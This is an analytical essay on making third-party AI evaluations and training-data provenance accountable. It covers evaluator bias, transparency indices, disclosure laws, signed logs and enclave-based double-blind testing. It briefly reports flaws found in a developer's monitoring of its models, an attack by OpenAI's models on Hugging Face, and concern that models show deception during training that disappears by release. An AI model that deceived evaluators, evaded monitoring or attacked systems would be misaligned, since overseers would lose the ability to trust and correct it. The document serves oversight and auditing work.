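The argument for working closely with developers is that outsiders otherwise see only what the developer publishes. METR learned from private data that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which an evaluator could not have learned from the report alone. Redwood and METR had access to the code when they found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Cooperation can help even before the evaluator starts work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff came across the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

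Critics of these arrangements reply that an evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill will tend to make judgment calls in the developer's favor, and rarely has to lie to do so. Evaluators decide which runs to disqualify, as METR did with GPT-5.4, how hard to push the model, and whether to put a worrying result in the summary or an appendix. The developer can also select for lenient evaluators, without pressuring anyone, by inviting back those it found reasonable.

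Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, suspects that both sides' positions are premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An evaluator therefore offers a judgement, and readers can learn little from it if they can't see the evidence. If she is right, even a completely independent evaluator would have written something like METR's redacted November report, and the remedy is to publish more evidence.

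The published record of 2026 supports the case for access fairly well, because it includes reports of specific flaws that evaluators could hardly have found from outside. It contains almost no evidence about bias. METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about bias, but METR is unpaid, well funded and famous, and a small company with one large customer might behave differently.

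### Comparing evaluators on different terms

Researchers have tested the worry about bias directly in pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several terms at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The inspectors could also check the auditors' work against a correct pollution reading, and no such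 reading exists for how dangerous a model is.

A similar experiment on AI evaluators could begin with the interpretation of transcripts, which is easy to repeat. Suppose D gives the same 200 transcripts to ten evaluators. Five, chosen at random, work for D and need its approval to publish. The other five are paid the same fee from a pool and publish freely. If the first group consistently counts fewer successes, the contract terms are the most likely explanation. With only ten evaluators, a small difference could easily be due to luck, and there may not be many more evaluators in the field.

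Testing access and bias together would require someone independent to plant flaws (say, ten) in a copy of D's monitoring system and keep the list.

| | Flaws found | Flaws published |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with D's code, needing D's approval | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluator with no inside access, free to publish | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluator with D's code, free to publish | 8 | 8 |

If the real results matched these invented ones, both camps would be right. The evaluator with inside access would find five more flaws than the outsider, but the approval requirement would keep half of the insider's findings from the public. The public would still learn slightly more from the insider than from the outsider, though D could change that by approving fewer findings.

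In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests of their own choosing on the other's released models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to be lenient but may have a reason to be unfair, and each company knew that the other would be testing its models too.

Some of the evidence needed to measure the effect of publication control already exists in the 61-page report that OpenAI has and the summary that the public has. A regulator that read both could list what the summary left out, then ask whether each omission protected a secret or only spared OpenAI embarrassment.

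## Whether an outsider can find out who did what

An outsider without a regulator's powers has to start with what developers publish, and their system cards can be informative about evaluations. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI credits particular tests to outside evaluators: SecureBio for biology, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks, METR for autonomy and Apollo Research for deception. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports Apollo's tests of an early version and a study of the model's welfare by Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit. Readers can usually tell who ran these tests, but not always who wrote the prompts or configured the environment.

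Neither card names a company that supplied preference data. Anthropic's card acknowledges the help of workers from outside platforms but, like the later card for Claude Opus 4.8, doesn't name the platforms. OpenAI disclosed more in 2021, when its WebGPT paper named Surge AI and gave that company's share of the data. If D followed current practice, its system card would name E and leave out V and W.

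### What two transparency studies found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of developers. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the set of companies had changed.

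Three indicators concern the people who make training data. A developer gets a point for each of these disclosures about its five largest sources of new human-made data:

- what the sources are
- what instructions it gave for making the data
- how the workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have

Two other indicators cover which outside organisations evaluated the model before release and which parties the developer contracted to evaluate its risks. Only five of the 13 companies named the contracted parties.

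The three labour indicators belong to a group of 12 on how developers acquire data. The companies' scores on that group are largely unrelated to whether they name their evaluators.

| Developer | Names the parties contracted to evaluate risk | Score on acquiring data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 92% |
| Writer | No | 58% |
| Google | No | 33% |
| Meta | No | 33% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 25% |
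| Amazon | Yes | 17% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 8% |
| xAI | No | 0% |

OpenAI's 8% is one point out of 12. IBM scored full marks, so a company can answer these questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have more reason than ordinary users to ask where the data came from. The 12 points also cover web crawling, licensing and synthetic data, so we can infer little about labour from a middling score.

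A developer can earn a point without the public learning the fact. If a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers generally award the point to a developer that explains this clearly. D might therefore earn a point by explaining that its contract with V is confidential. That is more honest than saying nothing, but outsiders still wouldn't know about W's workers.

Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not, including Anthropic, and these companies scored about half as high on average as those that submitted their own. Some of that gap may come from information the six would have disclosed if they had submitted reports.

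Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at many more documents but asked narrower questions. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how fully each document reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour behind data and content moderation. Scores ran from 0, for nothing on the subject, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

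Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. The difference probably exaggerates how much better outsiders are at reporting, because a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, whereas an outside study was included because it evaluated one of the subjects. Reuel and colleagues also left out reports that METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had produced with developers, since these cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their averages therefore don't show how well developers or outsiders report tests of dangerous capabilities.

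Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) mentioned data or moderation labour at all, and outsiders had written almost nothing about it. Outsiders can measure a model's bias by questioning it, but they can't find out that way who ranked its training answers. One of the ten people interviewed for the study, a developer's employee, said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

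### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't define "extent" or require the developer to name the evaluators. D could probably comply by writing that an outside company ran its cyber test.

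Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which could matter a good deal to an investigator because a fault may emerge long after release.

In the EU, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed all of it, xAI had signed part, and five, including Meta, had signed none. A signatory with one of the most capable models must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer must include any available reports by independent outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or justify having used none. The AI Office will therefore usually learn E's name.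 The public may get only a summary, which the developer must publish if it is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

The AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it has signed the Code. The official template covers all stages of training, including the late stages that use preference data. It has questions about public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, users' data and synthetic data, but none specifically about which firm hired the people who ranked the answers. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to make developers more open about training data. They are probably right about websites and licences, but D could complete the template without mentioning W.

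| Document | What it covers | Must it name contractors? | Who sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report on a new model | How far outside evaluators were involved | Not expressly | The public, with redactions |
| Model Report under the EU Code | Outside evaluators' reports and how the developer chose them | Evaluators in practice; data contractors no | The AI Office; sometimes the public gets a summary |
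| EU training-data summary | Kinds of data and their main sources | Not the firms that supply labour | The public |

Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, according to an AI governance digest by MINT Research. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. But these audits can only test compliance with existing duties, so if no law or company policy requires D to keep V's instructions, an auditor has no reason to criticise D for losing them.

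### A record for the training data

With a better record, an outsider could trace a batch from the guideline to the finished model. The record for the 50,000 comparisons on refusals might look like this (the dates and details are invented).

| | V's 20,000 comparisons | W's 30,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | D, version 4, 2 March | D, version 4, 2 March |
| Instructions the workers saw | V, version 2, 9 March | V, version 2, 9 March |
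| Organisation whose workers did it | V | W |
| Engaged by | D | V |
| Dates of the work | 12 March to 10 April | 20 March to 24 April |
| Checks on the answers | D reread 200 | V reread 600; D reread 300 |
| Check of the instructions against the guideline | None | None |
| Use | D trained the reward model on 19,400 on 6 May | D trained the reward model on 28,800 on 6 May |

The rows for the guideline and the instructions matter most. The record should come with copies of both documents, so that an investigator can compare them and notice within minutes that the sentence about household products is missing, whereas D's engineers had to work backwards from thousands of odd refusals. This record shows that nobody compared the documents, and the transfer record that D adapted from drug trials shows whose job that was.

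An entry of "none" is more useful than a blank, because a blank could mean that nobody checked or that somebody forgot to record the result. V should also give each worker a code and keep the matching names private. An investigator could then tell whether a pattern came from one careless worker or from all of them. If it came from all of them, that would suggest that the instructions caused it.

The date of use connects the batch to a particular model. D might buy comparisons in April, leave them out of the model it releases in May and use them in the next one. Without the date, V and W could get the blame or credit for a model that didn't use their work. D should also record the 1,800 comparisons it rejected and why, since the rejection rates, 4% for W and 3% for V, may reflect the quality of the work or only how D sampled it.

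In July 2026 Apollo proposed that independent assessors review training runs as well as finished models, according to MINT Research. At the deepest level of access, they would see every dataset the developer added partway through training, every training environment it swapped, and what it had noticed before each change. Apollo is concerned that a model may show signs of deception partway through training that are no longer visible by release. Assessors with this access would also learn when D used W's comparisons and whether D had already noticed the needless refusals.

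The proposal would fill a gap. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Anthropic checks its own training environments, but it has admitted that it did not catch some problems until after it had trained on the environments.

### A record for the cyber test

OpenAI's 2026 playbook for outside evaluations gives two examples of choices that changed a result. In one, a larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%. In the other, METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to 6 after reviewers disqualified some of the successes. Somebody who knew only the final score could not tell how much of it came from the model rather than from those choices. The record for E's 200 runs should therefore include the token budget and any decisions to disqualify successes.

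| | Entry | Organisation that vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | D's version of 11 May, with its cyber safeguards off | D |
| Prompt | Version 3, written by D; lists five tools | D |
| Environment | Build 11 for runs 1 to 80 and build 12 for runs 81 to 200; six tools installed | E |
| Network | No outside connections allowed; a trial connection failed before each day's runs | E |
| Operator and budget | E, 18 to 20 May; at most 300 turns a run | E |
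| Scorer | E's program looked for the flag; E's staff read all 3 successes and 40 failures | E |
| Changes | E replaced build 11 after run 80 to improve logging; it discarded no runs | E |

A reader can see from the prompt and environment rows that D listed five tools and E had installed six, even if neither organisation admits a mistake. The network row gives the result of a trial connection because that is stronger evidence than a promise that the environment is sealed. In the clinic case, E had made that promise in writing and was wrong.

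The scorer row also has to show which decisions a program made and which people made. Suppose E's staff later disqualify one of the three successes because the model found the flag in a file that should have been hidden. The rate falls from 1.5% to 1%. The record should show both figures, the reason for the change and which organisation made it, so that D can't choose the lower figure without telling anyone.

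### How signatures and signed logs work

A record in an ordinary spreadsheet is easy to alter after something goes wrong, but a digital signature makes later changes detectable. W could sign its delivery in four steps.

1. W puts the file of 30,000 comparisons through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.
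2. W writes the fingerprint into the record, along with the dates and the fingerprint of the instructions it received from V.
3. W's software combines the record with a private key, a secret number that only W should have. The result is the signature.
4. Anybody can use W's public key, a matching number that W publishes, to check that the signature fits the record. If V changes "30,000" to "20,000", the check fails.

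The last step works only if people know that the public key belongs to W. A trusted organisation can issue a certificate confirming this, as one does for a website.

Signatures protect individual records, but W could still throw away an awkward one and sign a replacement. A signed log makes that harder. Each new entry rₙ goes into the log with a fingerprint hₙ, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

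hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 12, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The log's owner could recalculate them all, so it should regularly sign the latest fingerprint and give it to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the owner then rewrites an earlier entry, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the auditor's copy.

The same idea lets W prove that one of its comparisons is in the batch without revealing the rest. Suppose D takes a fingerprint of each of the 50,000 comparisons, combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one is left, which D publishes. W's proof then needs only the comparison and 16 other fingerprints, because 16 rounds of pairing can cover up to 65,536 items. Sixteen SHA-256 fingerprints take up 512 bytes. D should add a random number to each comparison before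 fingerprinting it, or a rival could guess a likely question and answer and test whether their fingerprint matches.

D could adapt a format that software companies already use, such as in-toto. The owner of an in-toto project signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files go in and come out. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files they used and produced. D's plan could require V to start from version 4 of the guideline, and a check of V's record against the plan would fail if V had used version 3.

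SPDX, a format designed for listing the components of software, has also covered AI models and datasets since 2024. It has entries for who originated and supplied them and which data a model was trained or tested on. It would suit the list of batches in D's model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a format for signing models in 2025. The signature covers the fingerprints of all the model's files, so D and E could show that E tested the version D released. When the developer keeps the model's files private, as D probably would, outsiders can compare the published fingerprints but can't calculate them themselves.

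### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record is true. If E's engineer leaves a connection open and signs an entry stating that the network is closed, the signature is valid even though the entry is false. The signature would still be useful to the clinic, because E could hardly deny having made the statement.

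A signature also doesn't show that the work was good, or even that people did it. W could fill the file with a chatbot's answers and sign it as usual. Contributors to one of Scale's projects reportedly submitted text written by GPT. In the bleach case, every signature could be valid, and in-toto would correctly show that V started from version 4 of the guideline, but it would not show that V had left a sentence out.

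Omissions are even harder to trace, because an outsider can't examine a record that nobody made. Suppose E signs a record of 200 runs, but D's servers show that E started 260. The missing 60 might have been rehearsals, but if the model succeeded in nine of them, the true rate is 12 out of 260, or 4.6%, about three times the figure in the system card. E could prevent suspicion by registering the number of runs before the test and listing any it abandoned.

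The best protection is therefore to compare records that different organisations keep for different reasons. D counts sessions on its servers to manage its computers, and W counts hours to pay people. E could easily falsify its own run log, but it would need D's help to make the log agree with the records on D's servers. This check can still fail if D and E both prefer the lower number, so somebody outside both companies should be able to ask for the logs.

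### Learning later that a test was faulty

Some faults come to light only after everyone has signed, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its past cyber tests. Drawing on the incidents of 2026, a column in SC Media proposes that an evaluator's customers have the right to ask, months later, whether a fault the evaluator has since discovered affected their runs.

The right depends on the evaluator having kept a dated record of each run. The column's list includes the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards, whether customers shared the system, and a reference to the stored evidence. E could then search its records for the faulty version instead of having its staff reconstruct old settings from logs that may no longer exist.

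Suppose that in August, E discovers that build 12 had a broken tool, so no model could have found the flag in it. The record shows that build 12 was used for runs 81 to 200 and that all three successes came in earlier runs. D should discard the 120 runs on build 12, which raises the success rate from 1.5% to 3.75% (3 out of 80). Nobody has to repeat the test to learn that the published figure was too low, though D would be wise to repeat it because only 80 valid runs remain.

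Contracts usually require an evaluator to tell a customer about a problem only when it affects that customer's own data or test. The column would add a duty to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty system, even if the evaluator found the fault during another customer's test. This seems clearly right. Irregular notified several developers within days of hearing from Anthropic, but a smaller customer might not be told as quickly unless its contract required it.

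The proposal relies on the evaluator to search its own records honestly, even though the answer may cost it money. It also gives the right only to customers, though the people most affected may be outsiders. D has little reason to publish a correction that makes its model look more dangerous, and the clinic would not know to ask. The contract should therefore require E to send the result to an auditor or regulator as well, and D to correct its system card if a figure changes.

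### Letting the hardware vouch for the test

In August 2026 a group of organisations showed that part of a test record can be verified without taking anyone's word for it. Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluator could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and Google could not see the questions. When an outsider tests a model through a developer's servers, the developer normally sees the questions, which could then end up in later training data.

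The technical report *Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. MINT Research describes it in detail. The test ran in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read.

1. Google contributed the code that runs the model, and the evaluator, an auditing institute called AVERI, contributed its own code. Each could hide trade secrets in its code, but the hidden parts could call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network.
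2. Both sides approved the code.
3. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code it had loaded. Both sides could check this before handing over anything secret.
4. The weights and the encrypted questions went into the enclave, and the model answered.
5. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

The questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains the AILuminate safety test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with questions about harmful content in Singapore. The published accounts name who supplied the model, questions, software and grading, which is better attribution than many system cards offer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also credits Google's security, legal and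 engineering staff.

An attestation is stronger evidence than E's signature because it comes from the machine that did the work. E's engineer can sign a false statement about which program ran, but would have to defeat the hardware's protections to produce a false attestation. An attestation could therefore let D take less of the record's environment and network rows on trust.

The pilot did not fully achieve its design. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite so that the others could inspect it, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of its family, and it fitted on a single graphics chip. A much larger model would need many chips, which the report leaves as the next step. A cyber test like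 E's might be even harder, since it needs several machines that the model can attack.

Nobody published a safety score either, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model did. An attestation also can't show whether the questions were any good, because AVERI could have run a useless test just as secretly.

Similar methods could help with the training data. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can query a private training dataset without seeing its sensitive contents. An auditor could use such queries to count how many of D's comparisons mention a chemical and end in a refusal, and check whether W's share is unusual. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are talking to passed the audit.

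### Cost and secrecy

Keeping the records would take very little computing. The fingerprints of 50,000 comparisons take up 1.6 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The technical report estimates that even the enclave in Google's pilot should add less than 5% to the computing bill. It attributes the main expense to legal agreements and code review. Those costs fall hardest on small firms such as W, which, unlike Google, may have no lawyers. D could supply the record-keeping software and pay V and W for their time, since D benefits most from knowing what it bought.

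Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 indicators. Google said it withheld details of its training data because attackers might use them to plant harmful examples. D's full record would help an attacker, because it contains the guideline on refusals, the prompt, and the name and version of every system involved.

But most of that can stay private. As discussed under contracts, keeping the contents secret is easier to justify than keeping the names secret. D could divide the record into three parts.

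| Who gets it | Contents |
|---|---|
| The public | The names of V, W and E, the step each performed, the number of comparisons and runs, the checks, and any corrections |
| An auditor or regulator | The guideline, V's instructions, the prompt, the settings and the run logs |
| Nobody outside the firm concerned | Workers' names and other customers' material |

D could also publish the fingerprint of the private part in its system card. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but a court or regulator that obtained the documents two years later could use it to check that they were the ones D had held at release.

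Confidential filing has precedents. The FDA sees which duties a drug company has handed to a contractor, and under SB 53 large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. Filing the private part with such an office would let somebody investigate without revealing D's guideline to its rivals. It would also protect V and W, because D could not later change its account of what it had told them.

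However, filing records helps only if someone reads them. An office with a handful of specialists could easily receive thousands of records and open none. It would do better to examine a random sample and every record connected to a reported accident. Filing also doesn't help W get credit, because W can't win its next contract by pointing to a document that its customers aren't allowed to see, so the public part has to name W.

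D might reasonably delay some of this. If V is about to start a second project on the same kind of refusals, naming V could make it a target, so D could wait until that project is finished. An indefinite delay would be much harder to defend.

### How to tell whether the records are good enough

Nobody has yet shown that an outsider could use records like these to identify the right organisation. A fairly inexpensive trial could test this. Several developers and contractors would collect 20 past faults whose causes they have already established from emails and interviews. An independent reviewer would get only the records and have a day for each fault to name the organisation and the step responsible. A second reviewer would try the same task with only the public part of the records.

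Wrong answers would matter more than missing ones. If the first reviewer gets 16 cases right, can't tell in three and blames the wrong firm in one, the records are good enough to decide whom to question first but not who pays, because one of the reviewer's 17 accusations would be false. If the second reviewer gets only five right, either the public part of the records contains too little, or the public needs an auditor to read the rest for it.

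Faults that companies have already solved are likely to be the easier ones, so the trial would make the records look somewhat more useful than they are. The organisers could reduce this bias by asking a few contractors to introduce small errors into practice batches, such as a dropped sentence or a tool missing from a prompt, and to tell nobody else which ones.

The trial should also check whether the records are complete. An auditor could pick 50 test runs from a developer's server logs and 50 shifts from a contractor's payroll, then look for each of them in the records. If five of the 50 runs are missing, a success rate calculated from the records is unreliable, even if every entry is properly signed. The auditor would then need to find out whether those five were rehearsals or were left out because somebody disliked the results.
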